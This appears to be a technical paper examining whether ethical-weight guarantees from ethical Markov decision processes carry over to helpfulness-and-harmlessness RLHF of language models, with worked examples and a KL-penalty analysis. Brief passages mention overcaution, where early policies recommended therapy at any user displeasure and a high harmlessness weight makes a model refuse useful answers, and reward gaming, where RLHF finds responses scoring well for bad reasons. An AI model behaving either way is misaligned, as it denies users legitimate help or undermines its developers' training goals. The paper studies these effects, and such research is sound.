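# Do Weighting Guarantees from Ethical Markov Decision Processes Hold for Multi-Objective RLHF of Language Models?

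## Ethical decision processes and language-model training with several rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system (the agent) acts, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Designers usually want several things from one agent. A delivery robot should be quick but keep clear of pedestrians, and a chatbot should answer questions but decline to help with a bank robbery. The simplest way to train for two aims is to score each one separately and maximise a weighted sum of the scores. If the ethical score has too little weight, a big enough gain in speed or helpfulness will outweigh a violation.

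Two largely separate groups of researchers have worked on weighted sums of rewards. Machine ethics researchers study small simulated worlds, and have proved that some finite weight on the ethical reward makes every optimal behaviour ethical there. Researchers who train large language models use rewards that a second model has learned from human judgements. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, list examples of both in one short review. No published work seems to have applied the proof to a language model, so finding out whether it carries over requires comparing the two settings.

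### A small world with an ethical reward

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving to each next state after an action, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A multi-objective MDP replaces the single reward with a list of rewards, one per objective.

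Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, a conference paper from 2021, illustrate the idea with the Public Civility Game. Two agents walk to their goals, and a piece of garbage blocks the way of the one on the left. That agent is the learner; the other follows a fixed behaviour. The learner can throw the garbage aside, which may hit the other agent, or it can take the slower course of pushing it into a bin. Three rewards apply:

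- R0, for the learner's own goal: 20 on arrival and −1 at every other step.
- RN, for breaking a norm: −10 for throwing the garbage at the other agent, otherwise 0.
- RE, for a praiseworthy act: 10 for pushing the garbage into the bin, otherwise 0.

The expected total of each reward under a policy gives that policy's value vector, (V0, VN, VE). Three policies matter in this game.

| Policy | V0 | VN | VE | Weights on RN and RE for which it is best |
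|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Regimented: avoids hitting anyone, ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Ethical: uses the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The totals are smaller than the raw rewards because later rewards count for less. The published values fit a discount factor of 0.7 per step and arrival after three, four and five steps respectively. The bin reward of 10 comes four steps in, and 10 × 0.7⁴ is about 2.4. If this reading is right, hitting the other agent saves the learner two steps compared with using the bin.

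The unethical policy is best on V0 and worst on VN, so ranking the policies requires deciding how much each value matters. As Vamplew and colleagues explain, researchers therefore use a utility function to turn each value vector into one number, and the easiest choice is a weighted sum, or linear scalarisation. The weighted rewards form an ordinary single-reward MDP that standard algorithms can solve, but the weighted sum may fail to capture what the designer intended. With a weight of 1 on R0 and 0.5 on each ethical reward, the three policies score −0.33, 2.27 and 1.79, so the regimented policy scores highest. With the ethical rewards at weight 1, the scores are −5.33, 2.27 and 2.99, and the learner uses the bin.

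The game is an instance of an ethical MDP. In general, an ethical MDP has an individual reward R0, a normative reward RN that is never positive and punishes violations, and an evaluative reward RE that is never negative and rewards praiseworthy acts. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keep RN and RE separate so that an agent cannot learn to accumulate praiseworthy acts while disregarding some of the norms. A policy is ethical if its VN and VE are both the highest that any policy can reach. It is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest V0 among ethical policies. This order is lexicographic, so the agent's own goal only breaks ties between ethical policies. The motivating example is a robot that has to buy something and should never steal it, however much time stealing would save.

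An ethical weight is a number wE for which every policy that maximises the total of R0 + wE(RN + RE) is ethical-optimal. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a 2025 work that adopts these definitions, calls a scalarisation with this property an "ethical embedding". In the game, any wE above 0.7 is an ethical weight. By the existence theorem, every finite ethical MDP with at least one ethical policy has an ethical weight.

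### How RLHF trains a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer the way one can write down a reward of −1 per step. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore learns the reward from people's choices. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model.

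The preferences are comparisons. A person sees a prompt x and two responses and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means that people should choose A about 88% of the time. The reward model is itself a neural network, typically a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. Training adjusts it to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss,

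L = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))],

where y⁺ is the response that the person preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and E is the average over the dataset. If the preferred response leads by 2, a comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss before averaging; if it trails by 2, about 2.13. Only differences enter the formula. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes nothing, so comparisons alone never fix where zero lies.

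In the last step the language model becomes the policy. It receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this process tends to find responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this step:

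maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ πref).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the new policy π, of the log-ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under the reference model πref. A larger β keeps π closer to πref. The importance of this term varies greatly. In an early and influential application, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set β to 0.001. The divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 of a reward point, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

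RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence that Lambert calls post-training. The other parts include imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. RLHF still handles the preferences that nobody can check mechanically, such as those for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Why developers separated helpfulness from harmlessness

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected two datasets. For one, crowdworkers asked a model for help with a task and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. The datasets were kept separate because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. When someone asks for help with a robbery, for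 example, the model has to withhold help to be safe.

The conflict meant that reward models trained on only one of the datasets did much worse than chance on the other, having learned nearly the opposite of what it required. Some early policies also recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which Bai and colleagues attributed to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

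Bai and colleagues collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness, but they fitted their helpful-and-harmless reward model to a mixture of both, so the policy was trained on a single score rather than two rewards. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, gives the same account, with one type of model trained on helpfulness data only and another on both together. Bai and colleagues did try a weight on harmlessness, but it multiplied the harmlessness data's contribution to the reward model's loss. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by only 1.5% in their largest, with 52 billion.

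Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, went further and scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Their annotators ranked the same pairs of responses once for each quality, and the team fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harmlessness rankings. They did this partly to spare annotators from resolving the conflict between the two. Some newer evidence suggests that a single mixed scorer loses information. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained fifty-four reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. Of the test cases that at least one specialist model got right, the mixed model also got about 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This is a demanding standard, because it counts a success by any of the specialists. The models were also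 small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and Bai and colleagues had found that the conflict eases as models get larger. The result therefore supports keeping the scores separate but doesn't show that large models need it.

The two scores have to be combined. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, describe scalarisation, with fixed or changing weights, as the common practice. Scalarisation gives the language model and the garbage-pushing agent formally similar objectives.

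### Matching the parts

| Ethical MDP | Language-model training |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt, plus whatever the model has written so far |
| Action | The next token, or the whole response |
| Transition | The new token joins the end of the text |
| R0 | Helpfulness score |
| RN and RE | Harmlessness score (the cost with its sign reversed) |
| Ethical weight wE | Coefficient on the harmlessness score |
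| No counterpart | KL penalty |

The choice in the second row reflects two ways of describing text generation. In the token-level version, which *From r to Q* (2024) sets out, the state is all the text so far, the action is a token, and the transition appends that token to the text. In the other version, a contextual bandit, the model receives a prompt, picks one complete response, and the episode ends. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says the bandit version is appealing mainly because its transitions are deterministic, so the learner has no dynamics to explore. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the token-level process reduces to a bandit anyway, since each state is just a record of past actions. The distinction matters little for this comparison, because a bandit is a one-step MDP and a theorem about all finite MDPs covers it. Conversations in which the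 user replies between responses need an MDP with more than one step.

The rewards correspond less closely. R0 represents the agent's private goals, such as getting to work on time. Helpfulness, by contrast, is already something people value, and it has ethical content. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest answers.

Harmlessness is a single score, whereas the ethical MDP has two rewards, RN and RE. In the 2022 data, that score resembled RN much more than RE. Because the crowdworkers picked the more harmful response, the comparisons taught the model what to avoid but gave little guidance on what an excellent reply to a harmful request would be. Bai and colleagues wanted a model, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", that could explain the problem with such a request and perhaps talk the person out of the plan, and a reward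 for replies like these would be a true RE.

"Never positive" and "never negative" also require a meaningful zero, and Bradley-Terry scores have no natural one. Dai and colleagues supply a zero by asking annotators whether each response is safe, judged against fourteen categories of harm, and training the cost model to give unsafe responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs. But the cost still varies continuously among safe responses, whereas RN is exactly 0 for everything that breaks no norm. In the game, those exact ties let R0 affect which behaviour is chosen. With a learned score, two responses will hardly ever tie, so a strict rule of ethics first would choose a flat refusal over a useful answer that scored slightly lower on harmlessness. It is far from obvious that developers would want a language model that is ethical-optimal in that sense.

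### Three things called weights

The word "weight" has three meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

The ethical weight is a coefficient that the designer chooses before training, and its meaning depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies. If the Public Civility Game had used ethical rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10, the threshold would have been 7 instead of 0.7. The same issue arises with learned scores. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, a 2026 paper that trains on helpfulness and harmlessness, standardises each reward before weighting it. On one model, this raised a summary measure of the achieved trade-offs from 0.8481 to 0.8735.

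A Lagrange multiplier also multiplies a score, but training, rather than the designer, determines its value. The designer sets a limit, such as a maximum average cost, and training raises the multiplier when the model exceeds the limit and lowers it when the model is below the limit. Dai and colleagues use this method.

The weights of a neural network are its parameters, the numbers that training changes. Some methods train one copy of a model for each reward and then average the copies' parameters. Averaging the parameters with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6 is not guaranteed to have the same effect as applying those coefficients to the rewards. Below, "weight" on its own means a coefficient on a reward, and the other two meanings are called "Lagrange multiplier" and "parameter".

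### The question and its premises

Write H(x, y) for the helpfulness score of response y to prompt x, and S(x, y) for its harmlessness score, with higher meaning safer. Training with weight w and a KL penalty aims to maximise

E[H(x, y) + w S(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ πref).

Is there a finite w such that every policy maximising this quantity has the highest expected S of any available policy and, among the policies that reach that S, the highest expected H? If so, a developer will also want to know whether the model produced by an actual training run has this property, and what the property implies for a single response.

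In the ethical MDP the corresponding answers rest on several premises, some explicit in the theorem and others easy to overlook because the example is so small:

1. *The objective contains only the weighted rewards.* RLHF usually adds the KL penalty.
2. *The environment is finite and small.* The designer of the game can compare all the relevant policies and read off 0.7.
3. *Optimisation is exact.* The theorem concerns optimal policies, and a learner that stops short of one falls outside it.
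4. *The value set, meaning all the value vectors that policies can achieve, has corners.* In the game every weight above 0.7 selects the same point. On a smoothly curved boundary, different weights could select different points.
5. *The rewards are known and correct.* Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that someone has already expressed the ethical knowledge as rewards, and that at least one policy satisfies the ethical objective in full.
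6. *Safety on average is safety in every case.* RN is never positive, so a policy with a VN of zero has no chance of committing a violation. A score that takes both signs offers no such inference.

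## Why a finite ethical weight exists in a finite decision process

### The theorem and its proof

The existence theorem covers ethical MDPs with finitely many states and actions and known rewards. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues consider stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend on the current state but not on the time or on how the agent got there. They also assume that at least one policy is ethical, meaning that it maximises both VN and VE. Under these conditions, some finite wE > 0 is an ethical weight, so every policy that maximises the total of R0 + wE(RN + RE) is ethical-optimal. Fixing the weight on R0 at 1 loses no generality, because multiplying all weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

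The assumption that an ethical policy exists can fail. Suppose an ambulance driver can earn the reward for a rescue only by running a red light. The policy with the best VE then breaks a norm and the policy with the best VN gives up the rescue, so no policy is ethical. This cannot happen with a single ethical reward, because some policy in a finite MDP always maximises it. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) restates the theorem for this simpler case, which is also closer to RLHF with its single harmlessness score. But "ethical" then means only "as good as possible on this score", and the best available policy may still commit violations.

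The proof works by elimination. Ve denotes the sum VN + VE. If an ethical policy exists, any policy that is suboptimal on VN or VE is also suboptimal on the sum, so tracking Ve is enough.

A finite MDP with |S| states and |A| actions has at most |A|^|S| deterministic policies, which pick one action in each state. Suppose ρ is an unethical deterministic policy and π* is an ethical-optimal policy. In some state ρ has a lower Ve than π*, so each increase in wE adds more to the total for π* than to the total for ρ. Above some weight, π* therefore has the higher total in that state, and ρ is not optimal. Because there are finitely many unethical deterministic policies, one of these weights is the largest, and above it none of those policies is optimal. Every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so above this weight any such policy must be ethical. Ethical policies all have the same Ve,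 so the optimal ones are those with the highest value under R0, which makes them ethical-optimal.

The same result holds for policies that randomise. A randomising policy is optimal only if every action it might take is optimal, so it can only mix actions that the remaining deterministic policies also take.

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give a second proof. They put a weight of 1 − w on the individual value and w on the ethical value, and look at the lead of π* over an unethical policy with a higher V0:

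f(w) = (1 − w)(V0* − V0) + w(Ve* − Ve).

The lead is negative at w = 0 and positive at w = 1. Because it is linear in w, it crosses zero once and stays positive afterwards. The last step is again to take the unethical policy with the largest crossing point. Both proofs need finitely many policies at this step. With infinitely many, the crossing points could approach 1 with no largest one, and a weight of exactly 1 would ignore the agent's own goal.

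### The threshold in the Public Civility Game

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, turn the argument into a formula. In the notation used here, a weight is large enough if

wE > max over ρ and s of [V0(ρ, s) − V0(π*, s)] / [Ve(π*, s) − Ve(ρ, s)],

where ρ ranges over the unethical policies and s over the states in which ρ has the lower ethical value. The numerator is what the agent gains for itself by behaving unethically. The denominator is the ethical loss. Their version allows any policy that maximises the ethical reward as the point of comparison, and using the ethical-optimal one gives the lowest threshold.

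In the Public Civility Game, the value vectors of the three policies give these totals at weight w:

- Unethical: 4.67 − 10w
- Regimented: 2.27
- Ethical: 0.59 + 2.4w

The unethical and regimented policies score equally when 10w = 2.40, so the regimented policy scores higher once w exceeds 0.24. The regimented and ethical policies score equally when 2.4w = 1.68, so the ethical policy scores higher once w exceeds 0.7. The ethical policy's lead is 2.4w − 1.68 over the regimented policy and 12.4w − 4.08 over the unethical policy. Both leads grow with w, so the ethical policy scores highest of the three at every weight above 0.7.

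The threshold formula gives the same answer:

| Policy compared with the ethical one | Individual gain | Ethical loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.08 | 12.4 | 0.33 |
| Regimented | 1.68 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Throwing garbage at somebody saves the learner time, but the penalty is so large that a weight of 0.33 already makes it worse than using the bin. The regimented policy sets the threshold instead, because it is nearly as good ethically as the ethical policy and somewhat faster, so ruling it out takes a higher weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use this in their 2022 algorithm, which needs only the two value vectors with the greatest ethical value among those that are optimal at some weight.

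At an ethical weight of exactly 0.7, the two best policies tie at 2.27, so the weight must be greater than 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 0.71 in the 2021 experiment, and an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard single-reward algorithm, learned to take the garbage to the bin.

The 2022 version of the game has ethical rewards of 1 and −1, a tenth of their original size, and the other agent sometimes stands still on the first move. The regimented policy has an individual value of 1.43 and an ethical value of 0.12, compared with 0.59 and 0.24 for the ethical policy. These values are consistent with a regimented learner that uses the bin about half the time. The threshold is (1.43 − 0.59) / (0.24 − 0.12) = 7, the same as the change of scale alone would give, because the randomness halves both the individual gain and the ethical loss from skipping the bin.

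Neufeld proves that the size of a penalty does not affect which policies are ethical, since rescaling the penalty rescales every policy's ethical value by the same factor. The weight needed to make those policies optimal still depends on the penalty's size.

### Corners and curves

The threshold also has a geometric meaning. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with V0 on the horizontal axis and Ve on the vertical axis. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) considers finite discounted MDPs in which every state has some chance of being the starting state. It proves that the value set is a convex polytope, a solid shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and that a deterministic policy achieves each corner. With two objectives, the polytope is a polygon.

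All points with the same total V0 + wVe lie on a straight line, and a larger w makes the line flatter. Maximising the total means pushing the line outwards until it is about to leave the polygon. The last point it touches is usually a corner, and that corner stays optimal as w changes until the line becomes parallel to one of the two edges that meet there. The regimented policy, for instance, is best for every w from 0.24 to 0.7.

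Each edge of the polygon has a rate at which the agent gives up its own value for ethical value. Between the unethical and regimented corners, it gives up 2.40 of its own value for 10 units of ethical value, or 0.24 per unit. Between the regimented and ethical corners, it gives up 1.68 for 2.4 units, or 0.7 per unit. The rate rises towards the top because the polygon is convex, and an ethical weight is one that exceeds the rate on the last edge. No policy has more ethical value than the top corner, so the range of ethical weights has no upper limit. If several ethical policies exist, the top of the polygon may be a horizontal edge, and any finite weight above the threshold selects its right-hand end, where V0 is highest.

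Corners joined by an edge almost always belong to policies that differ in only one state, as Li and colleagues also show, so the threshold typically depends on a single decision. With five states and five actions per state, there are 3,125 deterministic policies, but only 20 of them differ from the ethical-optimal one in one state. The published algorithms don't use this shortcut. They compute the convex hull, meaning the policies that are optimal at some weight, and read the threshold from it, which takes a lot of computation in large processes. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) warns that sweeping through fixed weights can recover only points on the hull. A sweep can still find the ethical-optimal point, because that point is always a corner of the hull.

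A disc has no corners. Suppose an agent in a single state can choose any angle θ, and receives cos θ for its own goal and sin θ for ethical conduct. Its value set is a disc of radius 1, and the ethical-optimal point is the very top, (0, 1). For weight w the best point is

(1, w) / √(1 + w²).

The optimal policy's ethical value is about 0.707 at w = 1, 0.995 at w = 10 and 0.99995 at w = 100, but it does not reach 1 at any finite weight. The rewards are known, an ethical policy exists and the optimisation is exact, so the only missing premise is a finite set of actions.

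The boundary of the disc flattens towards the top, so each additional unit of ethical value there requires giving up more and more individual value. A point δ below the top has about √(2δ) more individual value than the top, so the ratio in the threshold formula is about √(2/δ). This ratio is 14 for δ = 0.01 and 141 for δ = 0.0001, and it grows without bound as δ approaches 0.

A threshold exists again when the agent has finitely many actions, although it may be high. If the agent can choose only among n evenly spaced angles, including straight up, the closest alternative to straight up is 2π/n away and the threshold is cot(π/n). This is about 2.4 for 8 actions, 32 for 100 and 318 for 1,000. The disc and polygon examples are elementary geometry and don't come from these papers. The theorem therefore guarantees that a sufficient weight exists but puts no general limit on its size. With the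 KL penalty in RLHF, there is again no finite threshold, as with the disc, even when the number of responses is finite.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates a similar contrast with a path-planning picture. Minimising path length plus a risk penalty gives a route that cuts through an unsafe region, while putting safety strictly first gives a longer route around it. The picture includes only one penalised path, so we can't tell from it whether a larger penalty would have kept the route out of the unsafe region, whereas on the disc no penalty is large enough.

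### More than one moral value

People who care about ethics usually value several things, some more than others. The 2023 paper by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore starts from a value system, a list of moral values in order of priority. The agent's own goal appears on the list as the value of "achievement", and it may not come first. An ethical policy is now one that is best in the lexicographic order. Such a policy always exists in a finite MDP, and it no longer has to maximise every ethical reward at once. In the ambulance case, the designer has to rank obeying the red light against the rescue, and the lexicographic optimum follows from that ranking.

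Their small example has one state and four actions, with objective 3 ranked first, then objective 1, then objective 2. The last two columns give the weighted totals under two sets of weights they propose.

| Action | Rewards (R1, R2, R3) | Weights (10, 1, 100) | Weights (3, 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (5, 4, −1) | −46 | 15 |
| a2 | (1, −2, 8) | 808 | 33 |
| a3 | (4, 3, 8) | 843 | 47 |
| a4 | (5, 3, 2) | 253 | 26 |

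Actions a2 and a3 tie on objective 3, and a3 scores higher on objective 1. Weights of 10, 1 and 100 seem a natural way to express a strict priority, since each step up in priority multiplies the weight by ten. Weights of 3, 1 and 4, which are much closer together, select the same action.

The general proof is by induction. It combines all the objectives except the top one into a single weighted reward, using weights that respect their order, and then applies the two-objective formula to that reward and the top objective. The argument as presented in the workshop paper needs a small repair. The lower weights have to settle ties among policies that are equally good on the top objective, and weights that pick the right policy for the lower objectives among all policies may not do so. For example, suppose the priorities are the same and three actions have rewards (1, 0, 1), (0, 10, 1) and (2,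 20, 0). The first action should win. On objectives 1 and 2 alone, the third action is best for any positive weights, so the induction would accept equal weights on those two. But then the second action beats the first, whatever the weight on objective 3. Discarding the actions that are suboptimal for the top objective before choosing the lower weights fixes this. In the example, the weight on objective 1 must then be more than 10 times the weight on objective 2. The remaining actions still form a finite MDP, so the theorem stands.

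A larger example is an autonomous car whose objectives are ranked safety first, then comfort, then achievement. The car earns 14 for arriving, loses 1 for each other step, and loses 10 for hitting a pedestrian or driving over a bumpy area. Fourteen policies are each optimal for some set of weights. The best policy for achievement alone scores 10 on achievement but −20 and −7.5 on the two ethical objectives, while the ethical policy scores 6, 0 and 0. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found that weights of 1 on achievement, 0.75 on comfort and 0.55 on safety suffice, and a Q-learning agent converged to the ethical policy.

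Safety has the highest priority there but the smallest weight, because one policy avoids both kinds of harm and no trade-off between safety and comfort is needed. The weights only have to be large enough to outweigh the time saved by causing harm. A designer who read them as priorities would wrongly rank safety lowest.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) is an extended version published in *Artificial Intelligence*. In it, the car's ethical behaviour differs with the order of the values, so the choice of ranking matters in some circumstances.

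### How a weighted sum can match a lexicographic order

This seems to conflict with the well-known fact that a single number cannot, in general, represent a lexicographic order, which Shakerinava and colleagues take as their starting point. Suppose a function f assigned a number to every point (x, y) of a unit square and respected the order, with x ranked first. For each x, the numbers f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) would mark the ends of an interval, and the intervals for different values of x could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, so there would be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1, which is false.

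The same conflict appears in choices under risk. In standard utility theory, the Continuity axiom requires that if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. Shakerinava and colleagues replace this with a "Safety First" axiom for one critically bad outcome, under which any chance of that outcome is worse than none. A finite weight cannot express this preference. If the outcome subtracts w points and a risky plan gains g points, the agent should accept the plan whenever the risk is below g/w. This threshold shrinks as w grows, but it stays above zero for any finite w.

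The theorem avoids this problem because it only requires the best policy in one particular MDP to score highest, which is much weaker than representing the whole order. In the four-action example, even weights of (1, 1, 1) achieve this, giving a3 a total of 15, against 10 for a4, 8 for a1 and 7 for a2. The ranking below a3 is wrong, since a2 should be second but comes last. An agent that finds the exact optimum never acts on that part of the ranking, but the error could matter for an agent that stops short of it.

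A finite MDP also limits how small the differences in risk between plans can be. In a four-step planning problem from Shakerinava and colleagues, each move out of a coloured state has a 0.1 chance of disaster. The chance of staying safe is therefore 0.9 to the power of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and any two of these values differ by at least 0.0729. If no plan gains more than G in expected reward over another, any ethical weight above G / 0.0729, or about 13.7G, leads to the same choice as putting safety first. An agent could reach smaller differences in risk by randomising, but choosing the riskier plan 1% of the time yields 1% of both the extra reward and the extra risk, so their ratio stays the same.

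Neufeld compared the two approaches in a miniature Pac-Man game with a rule against eating the ghost. One agent maximised a weighted sum, and the other put compliance first and used the game score to choose among equally compliant actions. After 9,000 training games, both agents had learned the same policy and ate an average of 0.142 ghosts per game, compared with 0.851 for an agent without the rule. This is good evidence that the two methods can agree, but neither had reached the ethical-optimal policy. When a separate program blocked forbidden moves during play, the same agents ate 0.001 ghosts per game and won more often, so better policies were available.

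Because the weight only has to match the optimum, it is specific to one environment. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed, but a change in the environment can make the weight too small. In the Public Civility Game, if arrival earned the learner 200 points instead of 20, the threshold would rise from 0.7 to about 6.1, using the discount factor of 0.7 that fits the published values. A learner that kept the old weight of 0.71 would go back to throwing garbage at the other agent, even though the ethical rewards and the layout of the street had not changed.

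The formula carries over to a language model in the simplest possible setting, with no KL penalty, a finite set of prompts and a cap on response length. In the bandit version of text generation, let y* be the safest response to prompt x, or the most helpful of the safest if there are several. The threshold, which follows directly from the 2023 formula although none of these papers derives it, is

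w > max over x and y of [H(x, y) − H(x, y*)] / [S(x, y*) − S(x, y)],

where y ranges over the responses to x that are less safe than y*. One weight has to serve every prompt, so the most demanding prompt sets it. Suppose that for some prompt a flat refusal scores 3.00 on harmlessness and −1 on helpfulness, and a useful answer scores 2.99 and 2. The ratio is 3 / 0.01, so this prompt alone calls for a weight above 300, and the effect of meeting it is that the model refuses.

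## How the KL penalty removes the finite threshold

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The threshold at the end of the last section holds only without a KL penalty. With one, no finite weight is an ethical weight.

Take one prompt and write R(y) = H(y) + wS(y) for the combined score of response y. Training aims to maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / πref(y)].

The solution is

π*(y) = πref(y) exp(R(y) / β) / Z,

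where Z is the sum of πref(y) exp(R(y) / β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange to get R(y) = β ln Z + β ln[π*(y) / πref(y)]. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only maximiser. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) uses the same rewriting for language models that learn from a teacher model. The formula for π* is much older, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through several fields, including statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

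The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential of the score. Because an exponential is never zero, every response the reference model can produce, including the worst, keeps a positive probability at any finite w. A reference model could in principle rule out some responses, but language models rarely do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that their token probabilities are usually nonzero, although the probability of a whole response can be extremely small.

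Unless all these responses score equally on harmlessness, the expected S of the optimal policy is below the highest achievable value, so w is not an ethical weight. The elimination proof fails because it relies on some deterministic policy being optimal, but with a KL penalty the only optimal policy randomises over all of these responses.

This also applies to longer interactions. *Advantage Matching* (2026) gives the same unique solution for processes with many steps, with R replaced by the highest total reward, minus later KL penalties, that the agent can expect after an action.

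*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every action keeps a nonzero probability and presents this as a protection against a model that always gives the same output. This helps when the surviving responses are alternative solutions to a maths problem, but harmful responses also keep a nonzero probability for the same reason.

### The civility game with a penalty

The Public Civility Game gives a sense of the size of the effect. Treat its three behaviours as three possible responses to one prompt, with the individual value as H and the ethical value as S. Suppose that the reference model produces each response a third of the time and that β = 1. The formula then gives these probabilities:

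| w | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical | Expected ethical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.3% | 8.2% | 1.5% | −8.99 |
| 0.71 | 0.4% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.02% | 32.7% | 67.3% | 1.61 |
| 2.62 | under one in a trillion | 1.0% | 99.0% | 2.38 |
| 6.46 | under one in a trillion | 0.0001% | 99.9999% | just below 2.40 |

A weight of 0.71 was enough in the original game, but here it produces the ethical response only about half the time, because that response scores only slightly higher than the regimented one (2.294 against 2.27). An exact maximiser of the scores would always choose the ethical response. Under the KL penalty, however, a lead of 0.024 multiplies its odds against the regimented response by only e^0.024, or about 1.02. The unethical response trails by 4.72, so it is already rare.

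The expected ethical value still increases with w, at the rate Var(S) / β, where Var(S) is the variance of the harmlessness score under the optimal policy at the current weight. This is a standard property of exponential formulas like the one for π*. A higher weight therefore always makes the optimal policy safer on average, as long as the possible responses differ in safety. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem's, and the improvement never stops, which also shows that there is no finite threshold.

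The second half of ethical-optimality fails too, because even an infinite weight w would not make the model choose the most helpful of the safest responses every time. If two responses have the same harmlessness score, w cancels from their odds, which depend only on the reference model and on the helpfulness difference divided by β. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, a response that is one point more helpful is only 2.7 times as likely as an equally safe alternative.

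The penalty moves the solution off the boundary of the polygon. At w = 0.71, the policy has an expected individual value of 1.434 and an expected ethical value of 1.164. A mixture of only the regimented and ethical responses could reach the same ethical value with an individual value of 1.455. The difference arises because the penalty keeps a small share of unethical responses in the optimal policy.

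*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports a related trade-off in actual training. With a KL penalty, a model close to its optimum can make bad outputs rarer only by giving up some of its total return, which includes the penalty. The experiment showing this used a coefficient of 10, which the paper describes as high. With coefficients of 0.1 and 1, the results were essentially the same as without a penalty. The exact guarantee fails in principle at any β above zero, but whether the effect is noticeable depends on how large β is relative to the differences in reward.

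### A logarithmic rule for the weight

If no weight removes a worse response, a developer can still ask for a weight that makes it rare enough. Let y* be the better response and y a less safe one, and suppose the odds of y against y* should be at most δ. Under the optimal policy these odds are

π*(y) / π*(y*) = [πref(y) / πref(y*)] × exp{[H(y) − H(y*) − w(S(y*) − S(y))] / β}.

Setting this to at most δ and solving for w gives

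w ≥ [individual gain + β ln(reference odds / δ)] / ethical gap.

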